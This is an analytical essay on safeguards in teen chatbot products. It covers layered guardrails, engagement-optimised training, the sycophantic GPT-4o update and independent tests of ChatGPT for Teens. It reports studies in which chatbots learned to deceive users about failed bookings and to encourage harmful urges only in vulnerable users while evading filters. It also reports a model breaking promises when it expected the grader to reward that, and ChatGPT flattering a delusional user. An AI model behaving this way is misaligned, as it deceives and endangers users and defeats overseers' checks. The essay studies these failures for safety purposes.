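The same message may also trigger an alert to parents, but only if a parent's account is linked to the teenager's. When its software detects possible self-harm, OpenAI has a small team of trained people review the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI also notifies parents if it bans their teenager's account over conversations about violence, and in August it added alerts about eating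 disorders.

If OpenAI mistakes a teenager for an adult, the classifiers and the model's ordinary training for a crisis still apply. But the teenager loses the stricter rules and the default content setting, and probably has no linked parent.

### Defence in depth

Engineers call this defence in depth. At a nuclear power station, for example, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. The psychologist James Reason compared such barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

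Layering guardrails can greatly reduce the share of dangerous chats that get through. Suppose a chatbot has three layers, and each misses 10% of dangerous chats. (These numbers, and those that follow, are invented.) If the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of dangerous chats would get past all three. That is ten in every 10,000.

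Suppose 8% of dangerous chats are hard to detect, and each layer misses 90% of those. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous chats overall, it must miss about 3% of the rest. Within each group, the layers fail independently.

| | Easier chats | Hard chats | All dangerous chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chats | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |
| Misses by each layer on its own | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Chats that all three layers miss | fewer than 1 | 583 | about 583 |

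About 5.8% of dangerous chats now get past all three layers, 58 times as many as before. Each layer still misses 10% on average, so testing the layers separately would not reveal the change.

A fourth layer with the same weaknesses would only reduce the 583 misses to about 525. A much cruder layer that missed half of all dangerous chats, hard and easy alike, would reduce them to about 292. So a company should generally look for a layer that fails on different chats from the others, even if its average score is poor. A friend or teacher who notices that a teenager has stopped coming to lunch may be such a layer, because what they notice doesn't depend on what the teenager types.

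Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes several safeguards fail together. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the backup generators. The plant had plenty of generators, but most were in places the same wave could flood.

### What makes a chat hard for every layer

Several layers can miss the danger in a chat when it isn't in any one message. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss such a case, and the model may too. Human reviewers won't see it unless something flags it. Safety context addresses this weakness, and Astra improved on all the test sets for such conversations.

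Wording can also make several guardrails fail at once. A teenager may use new slang, write in a language with little training data, or present a plan as fiction. If a company trains its chatbot and classifiers on similar text, they may all misinterpret the same phrase. They may also rely on the same mistaken definition of harm. If the people who write the rules haven't thought of a danger, such as a new way of hiding an eating disorder, neither the model nor the filter has instructions to look for it.

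Emotional attachment that builds slowly gets past several layers of guardrails in the same way, and the user doesn't want to report it. OpenAI's rules against encouraging emotional dependence are meant to address this problem.

Age sorting is the clearest common cause of failure in ChatGPT for Teens, because misclassifying a minor as an adult turns off several protections at once. Even if those protections all worked perfectly, a 12% error rate would leave about one minor in eight without them.

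Readers can learn little from published scores about how often layers fail together. OpenAI runs its main tests for harmful content on the model without the surrounding safeguards, to check that the model behaves well by itself. That is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers catch the cases the model gets wrong. To find out, a company would have to run the same dangerous chats through every layer and report how many got past all of them.

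### The charge of bolting safety on

A defender of layered guardrails can argue that training is part of how a company builds a model, in reply to critics who say that OpenAI added safety to an adult product as an afterthought. When OpenAI trains Astra not to present itself as a substitute for a teenager's friends, it changes the model's behavior, and neither a parent nor a teenager can reverse that change in a settings menu.

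The switch-off test is stricter, since a model that has learned to refuse romantic roleplay can still write it. The defender can respond that this ability often can't be separated from useful ones. A model that couldn't write a jealous lover would be less help to a student reading *Othello*. The memory that makes a chatbot feel like an old friend also lets it recall that a student always gets stuck on fractions. Removing either capability would deprive all users of its benefits, including those who were never at risk, whereas a guardrail can in principle block only the harmful use.

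This is a good reply for abilities but a weaker one for features with little benefit to lose, such as a character that pleads with users to stay, which nobody needs in order to study Shakespeare. It is also weaker for rules that depend on age. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse romantic roleplay when it knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so the rule is inside the model but still depends on the age system. OpenAI's rule against encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships covers users of every age. That rule can still fail, but not because someone entered a false birthday, so it is the closest of the teen version's rules to safety by design.

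### Upkeep

Layers also need continual maintenance, because each model update changes what every other layer has to handle. OpenAI's August 2026 update improved ChatGPT's answers on health and sharply reduced factual errors. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, with software playing a difficult user, the share of unacceptable messages tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

OpenAI disclosed the fall and released the model. Its trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The live trials may well have been more reliable, since the simulations were deliberately extreme. But they may have included too few dangerous conversations to reveal a change.

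The same update made the model worse at avoiding disallowed sexual content, with acceptable replies to difficult prompts falling from 97.0% to 91.4%. OpenAI said that a safeguard outside the model stops graphic erotic content from reaching users, and that further restrictions apply to those it believes are under 18. This is how defence in depth is meant to work, with one layer compensating for a weakness in another. But OpenAI was also relying more on that safeguard than it had in June and, for minors, on correctly identifying them as under 18.

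## Whether training for engagement defeats the safeguards

The arithmetic on layered guardrails used a fixed miss rate for each layer. In practice the rate depends on what the chatbot writes, and training for engagement changes what it writes. If the training favours replies that do harm in ways a filter doesn't recognise, the filter's miss rate will rise even though the filter hasn't changed.

### How Chai kept people talking

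Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), its researchers gave an unusually frank account of how they made these chatbots harder to leave. They started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. GPT-J is tiny by today's standards, but the rest of the method would work with any model.

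Next, the researchers needed examples of engaging replies. Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so they took their labels from what users did. They counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and counted the last reply or two before the user left as not engaging. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether users pressed a button to get a different reply.

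They used the labels to train a reward model, which was a second and much smaller language model. It estimated

R(reply) = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far),

the probability that a reply is engaging, given the reply and what came before it. "Engaging" means only that the reply would earn the label. A label based on continued conversation can't distinguish a user who stayed because the story was good from one who stayed because the character seemed upset.

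For each user message, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four. The reward model scored them and the app sent the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts, and it leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but it also took more computing time, and adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

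In A/B tests, the best reward models made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention after 30 days by more than 30%. The effect on each measure depended on the label.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

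The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A company that wants users to return next month may therefore have little use for a chatbot that only prolongs conversations. The researchers judged success by conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and retention, none of which shows whether the conversations benefited users.

Developers still judge chatbots by engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated improvements to chatbots in a live product, treats the breadth and depth of engagement as the primary indicators of success in every A/B test. Breadth reflects how often users engage at all, and depth reflects how much they engage once they start.

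### Four replies and a filter

Suppose a teenager tells a companion chatbot at midnight that it's time for bed. The chatbot drafts four replies, a reward model scores each for engagement, and a classifier scores each for harm. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Draft reply | Engagement | Harm | Engagement minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says goodnight | .62 | .05 | .57 |
| Asks one more question about the day | .71 | .20 | .51 |
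| Says it will be lonely until morning | .84 | .45 | .39 |
| Begs the teenager not to go | .93 | .80 | .13 |

With no safeguard, the app sends the reply that begs. A filter that blocks replies with harm scores above .50 removes that one, so the app sends the most engaging of the other three, the one about being lonely. The filter has worked as intended and the teenager is better off, but this reply is also the most harmful one the filter allows. If the company tightens the filter to .40, the app sends the extra question, which is again the most harmful reply allowed.

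The company could instead subtract the harm score from the engagement score and send the reply with the highest result. The app would then say goodnight. This penalty lowers a reply's score even for harm below the threshold, which a filter ignores.

A penalty works only if it is large enough. If the company subtracts only a fifth of the harm score, the begging reply again scores highest, at .77, so a weak penalty does worse than the filter. Saying goodnight scores highest only when the weight on harm is more than six-tenths of the weight on engagement. A company could sensibly use both methods, with a penalty to guide the choice and a filter to rule out the worst replies.

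Both methods also need a roughly accurate harm score. If the classifier does not count loneliness as a harm and scores the third reply at .10, that reply passes the filter and still has the highest score after the subtraction. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) proposes training companions with a penalty of this kind, using a classifier to detect patterns such as sympathy that reinforces a user's plan to eat less.

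The example assumes that the more engaging replies are also the more harmful ones. If the most engaging reply were harmless, the filter would have nothing to remove. Some evidence from real chat logs supports this assumption. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer.

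These correlations don't show that romance kept people talking, since people who already intend to chat for a long time may be more likely to turn romantic. But a reward model trained on Chai's labels learns from the same sort of correlation, so it would probably give romantic messages high scores whether or not they prolong conversations.

### When selection makes a bad habit more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when choosing high-scoring replies makes an unwanted trait more common. For best-of-N selection, the result is

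change in the share of replies with the trait = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Here g is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. U is the reply's rank, the share of the model's possible replies that score no higher. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when replies with the trait tend to rank near the top.

For example, suppose one in ten of the chatbot's drafts flatters the user, and the reward model ranks every flattering draft above the others. The app will send a flattering reply whenever at least one draft flatters. With four drafts, the chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With 16 drafts, it is about 81%. Each draft is still only 10% likely to flatter, but users see far more flattery. If the scores were unrelated to flattery, 10% of the replies sent would flatter, however many drafts the chatbot produced.

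To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Drawing more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens whatever behaviour the reward favours, including truthfulness.

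Shapira and colleagues also derived a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. They didn't test that exact penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Such agreement is hard to detect because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults.

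### Meta's heart reactions

Meta tried this kind of training on a product with real users. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. New users whose share of replies given hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

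The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train versions of Llama, Meta's language model. Every version was also trained with rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then compared them in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in "love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
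|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | about −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction nevertheless says the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous. But models assigned these scores, so a lower score doesn't show that anybody was hurt. The 28% increase was also small in absolute terms, from about 1 to 1.3 replies per 1,000.

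Han and colleagues noticed that the heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses them. They tried using a safety classifier to filter the misleading examples out of the training data, but this barely reduced the bias. So they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The safety score still fell, which suggests that the safety reward's weight was too small to fully offset the heart model's influence.

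Meta's model learned to end conversations when it was trained on users' heart reactions, although the usual complaint about training for engagement is that it produces chatbots that won't let people go. Users tend to give a heart as a closing gesture, so the training data contained many hearts on farewells, and the model began to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was still typing.

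Supporters of safety by design want some of this behaviour, since they ask for a chatbot that answers and then stops. But Meta got it by accident, and a chatbot that hurries a distressed person out of the conversation isn't safe either. The resulting behaviour depends on the signal used in training. Training on hearts rewarded cheerful farewells, while training on Chai's label for continued conversation would reward whatever keeps a user typing. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a slow harm such as dependence is most likely to develop.

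### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

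OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

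Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, though none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users also liked the new version in A/B tests. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and released the update.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred one that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going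 and flattered users excessively. OpenAI's staff later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to tone down the flattery. This was a guardrail that left the trained tendency in place. The next day, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model. This addressed the training itself, but only partly, because the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

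OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception, even when the A/B test results look good. It had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes, so outsiders couldn't check them.

Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI was due to retire it in February 2026, and that some of them protested.

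### A/B tests as a form of training

If a company releases only the chatbot versions that win A/B tests, the tests shape the product as well as measure it, much as a breeder shapes a line of dogs by choosing which ones have puppies. After enough rounds, the chatbot will have whatever traits make people return, even if no engineer intended them and no reward model scored them.

OpenAI's choice of HH closely resembles the example of the four replies, except that OpenAI was choosing among models. Safety tests removed the candidates that did badly on what the tests measured, but the tests did not penalize flattery. OpenAI then released the candidate that users liked best.

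Selection by A/B test is weak compared with training on a reward model. Picking one of eight versions supplies at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, and OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Chai's reward model, in contrast, learned from millions of labelled replies. A/B tests can also favour good traits, since people return to a chatbot that gives correct answers.

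An A/B test comes last and measures the combined effect of all changes, including the safeguards. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to encourage lonely users to call a friend. If some of them do and spend less time on the app, the new version will look worse than the old one. A company that requires each new version to increase how often users return, which it may have sound business reasons to track, would then discard the improvement without anyone having decided against safety. OpenAI's promise to overrule good A/B results addresses this problem only if someone has noticed what is wrong with the winning version.

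### A simulation with vulnerable users

Researchers have used simulated users to test whether safeguards stop a chatbot from learning to manipulate vulnerable people, because training it to do so on real people would be unethical. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations with the retrained chatbot, and repeated the process.

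In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as to take drugs. When the users rewarded encouragement to act on the urge, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to provide it. The researchers then changed most of the users so that they rewarded only good advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% proper advice.

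Training favours treating the two groups differently because doing so earns more approval than treating everyone alike. The different treatment also makes the harm hard to find, since a tester who tried the chatbot with a hundred typical users might see two bad conversations, or none.

The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard during training. One, mixing in examples of safe behaviour from standard datasets, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

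The other was a filter: a separate, more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that were left, which played the same role as the reply about being lonely until morning.

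The filter had a stranger effect when the chatbot's task was to book travel. The booking tool always failed, and users gave the chatbot poor marks when it admitted this. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Users who were lied to would eventually discover that they had no ticket, but those who were talked out of the trip might never realise that the chatbot had steered them away from buying one.

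Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the problem. After training, the chatbots often scored no worse on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safe examples into the training improved some of their scores but hardly changed how they treated vulnerable users, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that its safeguard worked.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

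The experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is in real products. The users were language models following instructions, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones proved unstable. The largest model had 27 billion parameters. Such training might affect a stronger model less, or it might produce subtler ways of getting approval. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people reward harmful replies, and the GPT-4o episode makes that easy to believe.

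Later experiments have found similar effects, though not uniformly. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to write social media posts that simulated readers would prefer. After training, one model's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, despite instructions to stay truthful. The other model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Across the study's sales, election and social media tasks, harmful content usually increased with popularity.

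Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing such steering. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a study in which Sabour and colleagues gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This suggests that a company can't count on users to complain about such advisers. The study doesn't show that training for engagement produces them, because the hidden objective came from instructions rather than training.

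More recent research concerns what a model learns from being rewarded in training. It may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward. The second tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

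Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

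Late in training, the copy of the model that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's behavior depended more on what it believed the grader wanted as training went on.

The tasks mostly involved coding, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward in one kind of work but not in another. Nobody has shown the same behavior in a companion app. If it did occur in a chatbot graded on predicted engagement, the chatbot might try tactics that no user had ever rewarded, because it expected them to score well. If the grader included a harm classifier, the chatbot might learn what the classifier accepts rather than what is good for the user. The 9% figure is encouraging because even a reward-seeking model mostly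 kept its word when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

### Filters during training and filters in use

These experiments are a good reason not to rely on filtering training data while still rewarding engagement. Meta's filter barely reduced the bias against refusals, and the filters in the simulation left enough borderline examples for the chatbot to learn from. Changing the reward is more promising, though it needs a good measure of harm with a large enough weight.

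These results are much less relevant to a filter that checks replies before they reach the user, because such a filter can block a harmful reply whatever the chatbot has learned. Williams and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but the judging models in the simulation could recognise most of the harm in the therapy and political conversations, so they might have stopped many of those replies. They would probably have missed the subtler steering in the booking conversations.

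A filter applied only in use also has an advantage over one applied during training, because a chatbot that never learns from the filter's decisions can't adapt to them. The company can easily lose this advantage by training its next model on user feedback. Users can give feedback only on replies that get past the filter, so the training rewards the most engaging replies the filter allows, and the model adapts to the filter. Irvine and colleagues planned to do this, using the latest conversations to retrain both the chatbot and its reward model. A/B tests can have the same effect more slowly if the company runs them with the filter on and keeps the winning versions.

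A company could guard against its chatbot getting around the harm filter by keeping one harm classifier out of training and selection and using it only to check the finished product. If that classifier began to detect more harm while the amount detected by the filter stayed flat, the company would know this was happening. To catch harms that develop gradually, the company would have to run the classifier on whole conversations.

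Such a check would be harder for outsiders. According to *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, platforms rarely disclose what they reward in training. A parent or regulator who learns that an app has a filter usually can't find out whether the company has also trained the chatbot to keep people talking.

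## How well added safeguards work in products for teenagers

Outsiders can't see what a company rewards in training, but they can open accounts as teenagers and record what the finished product does. The most informative test of this kind is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After OpenAI announced its teen version on 18 August, the testers confirmed that their accounts had the new version and reran the same prompts.

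Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They used accounts for fictional 13-year-olds with a linked parent and fictional 17-year-olds without one. For the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts in advance and decided that 201 called for a referral, such as a hotline number or advice to see a doctor. Testers then checked whether each reply gave one.

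OpenAI released new models in August and September, so a difference between the before and after results might come from a new model rather than from the teen settings. Small differences may also be due to chance, because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently on different days.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. The institute takes money from charities and industry, including companies whose products it rates, and says it keeps complete editorial independence. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) lists OpenAI among the funders of the institute's parent body, Common Sense Media, and Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) adds OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI's funding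 evidently did not make the rating lenient. But Common Sense Media had advised teenagers against using chatbots for emotional support well before these tests, so the individual measurements deserve more weight than the overall rating.

### What ChatGPT refused

In the institute's tests, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or extreme dieting. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for help with it, ChatGPT declined, recognised signs of physical danger in what she described, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. Clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the content sound, and in some areas better than in the summer.

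ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay just as firmly before teen mode launched, so those refusals are evidence for OpenAI's older safeguards but little evidence about teen mode. It handled violent roleplay less well. OpenAI forbids first-person violent roleplay for under-18s, but ChatGPT sometimes said it wouldn't play a scene and then played it. It also played a romantic partner in subtler exchanges, although it refused obvious requests to do so.

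### Replies to a teenager in crisis

These are the results for the 201 prompts that called for a referral, all sent from the accounts of 13-year-olds with a linked parent.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
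| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the fourth row. The rate there fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies that could easily be due to chance. The ten-point falls for hotlines and named professionals are harder to attribute to chance.

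Of all the replies, 94% recommended a trusted adult, so at least about three-quarters of the replies without a referral must have done so. That advice may be enough for a teenager with a sensible parent nearby, but it is much less useful to one who is alone at night or afraid of the adults at home.

The institute also separately assesses five severe harms and wants a referral in at least 95% of the replies that warrant one. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. On suicide and self-harm, it gave some kind of referral 88% of the time in both rounds. On disordered eating, it improved from 78% to 83%.

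The share of replies that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and by half for psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. These uneven changes look more like a side effect of a new model or new instructions than a deliberate decision to give depressed teenagers fewer hotlines.

The replies were also about half as long as before, which should help someone who is upset. But their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on the same prompts, so a 13-year-old may not understand a short sentence about electrolytes any better than a long one.

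OpenAI disputes the overall picture. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's reply that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotlines displayed to under-18s over the same period, but gives no figures. Both claims can be true, because the institute measured how often a fixed set of serious prompts got a referral, while total hotline displays also go up if more teenagers mention suicide or if ChatGPT shows a number to people who don't need one. ChatGPT gave the institute's testers a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 called for one. Teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them before they need one.

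### Fewer questions, but still invitations to stay

Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 serious prompts contained a question, and 28% ended with one. Afterwards, 13% contained a question and 2% ended with one. Supporters of safety by design want a chatbot that answers and then stops, and OpenAI moved closer to that on this measure. But many of the missing questions were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint or was having trouble breathing, which clinicians ask because the answer changes what should happen next. A chatbot that stops asking questions altogether loses these checks as well as the questions that only prolong a chat.

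ChatGPT's replies still encouraged teenagers to keep talking to it. One reply to a tester who described growing signs of psychosis ended with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." The institute also sent 168 prompts that tested, among other things, how ChatGPT presents itself to a young user. The replies from before and after the launch were mostly alike. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, the replies in both rounds treated the concern as serious but included the line "You don't have to stop talking to me."

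ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI already had the right rule for under-18s, which tells the model not to encourage emotional dependence, but the model didn't follow it consistently. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who had no part in the tests, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that ChatGPT's humanlike language is not okay for children and probably not for adults.

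ChatGPT also interrupted some conversations about crises with requests for feedback. Deep into one about psychosis, it prompted the tester to choose between two replies to help evaluate a new version. An hour into another, about disordered eating, it prompted the tester for an App Store rating. If OpenAI uses these answers as it has used other feedback, a distressed teenager's preferences will help shape the next model. Training on user feedback is how the company came to release a sycophantic GPT-4o in 2025.

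Reminders had little visible effect. Testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and none in some three-hour sessions. They also asked for a finished assignment in 80 runs with Study Mode, which guides students through their homework, turned off. A reminder to use the mode appeared in 91% of those runs, but ChatGPT did the assignment in all of them, compared with about 80% before the launch. The testers were following a script and always continued after a reminder, so the result doesn't show how many real students would switch to Study Mode, but it does show that the reminder leaves the decision entirely to the student. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately made the homework controls flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers.

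### Alerts that didn't arrive

To test the alerts to parents, the institute opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then played four invented teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the start. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

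The institute's other crisis tests, which went on for weeks, produced four alerts. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious message and another arrived three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour, which is an improvement if it holds up on more than one account. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, and no more came although the testers kept raising the same subjects.

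The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying messages, and that a first disclosure won't trigger an alert however serious it is. OpenAI says instead that linked accounts take about three hours to become active and that the testers didn't wait long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, responded in a statement to NPR that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

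The institute doesn't say how many accounts that was, or how much of each conversation took place after the waiting period. The accounts that did produce alerts had been linked for weeks, which is consistent with both OpenAI's explanation and the institute's. So the evidence that a first disclosure never triggers an alert is weaker than the headline suggests. But the waiting period still matters, because OpenAI described it in its help pages only after reviewing the institute's draft. Until then, parents who linked accounts one evening because they were worried had no way of knowing that the alerts weren't working yet.

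### Why even a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Few teenagers are in crisis at any one time, and this makes alerts difficult for any general chatbot. Suppose that a company has 1,000,000 teenagers' accounts and that 1,500 of them belong to someone in crisis. Its detector has 95% recall, meaning that it finds 95% of the crises, and it raises a false alarm on only 1% of the other accounts. (All the numbers are invented.)

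| | In crisis | Not in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| Detector raises an alert | 1,425 | 9,985 |
| Detector stays silent | 75 | 988,515 |

The detector raises 11,410 alerts, and about one in eight (1,425) is correct. Most of the parents the company contacts will have a frightening conversation with a child who was writing a story or asking about a friend. Some of those children may conclude that they can't raise such subjects anywhere.

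Even a correct alert can do harm. One of the institute's four fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and an alert telling him about her despair might have put her in more danger.

The company can hire people to review cases before it contacts anyone, as OpenAI does. The reviewers would have to read eight conversations for every crisis they confirmed, quickly enough for the alert to be useful. The company can also wait until the detector has flagged an account on two separate occasions. If the detector's errors on the two occasions are independent, it will find 1,354 of the crises and raise about 100 false alarms, so about 93% of its alerts will be right.

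With that rule, however, a first disclosure can't trigger an alert. This would produce the pattern the institute describes, though OpenAI hasn't said its system works this way. The gain in accuracy would also be smaller in practice, because a teenager who writes dark fiction is likely to set off the detector both times.

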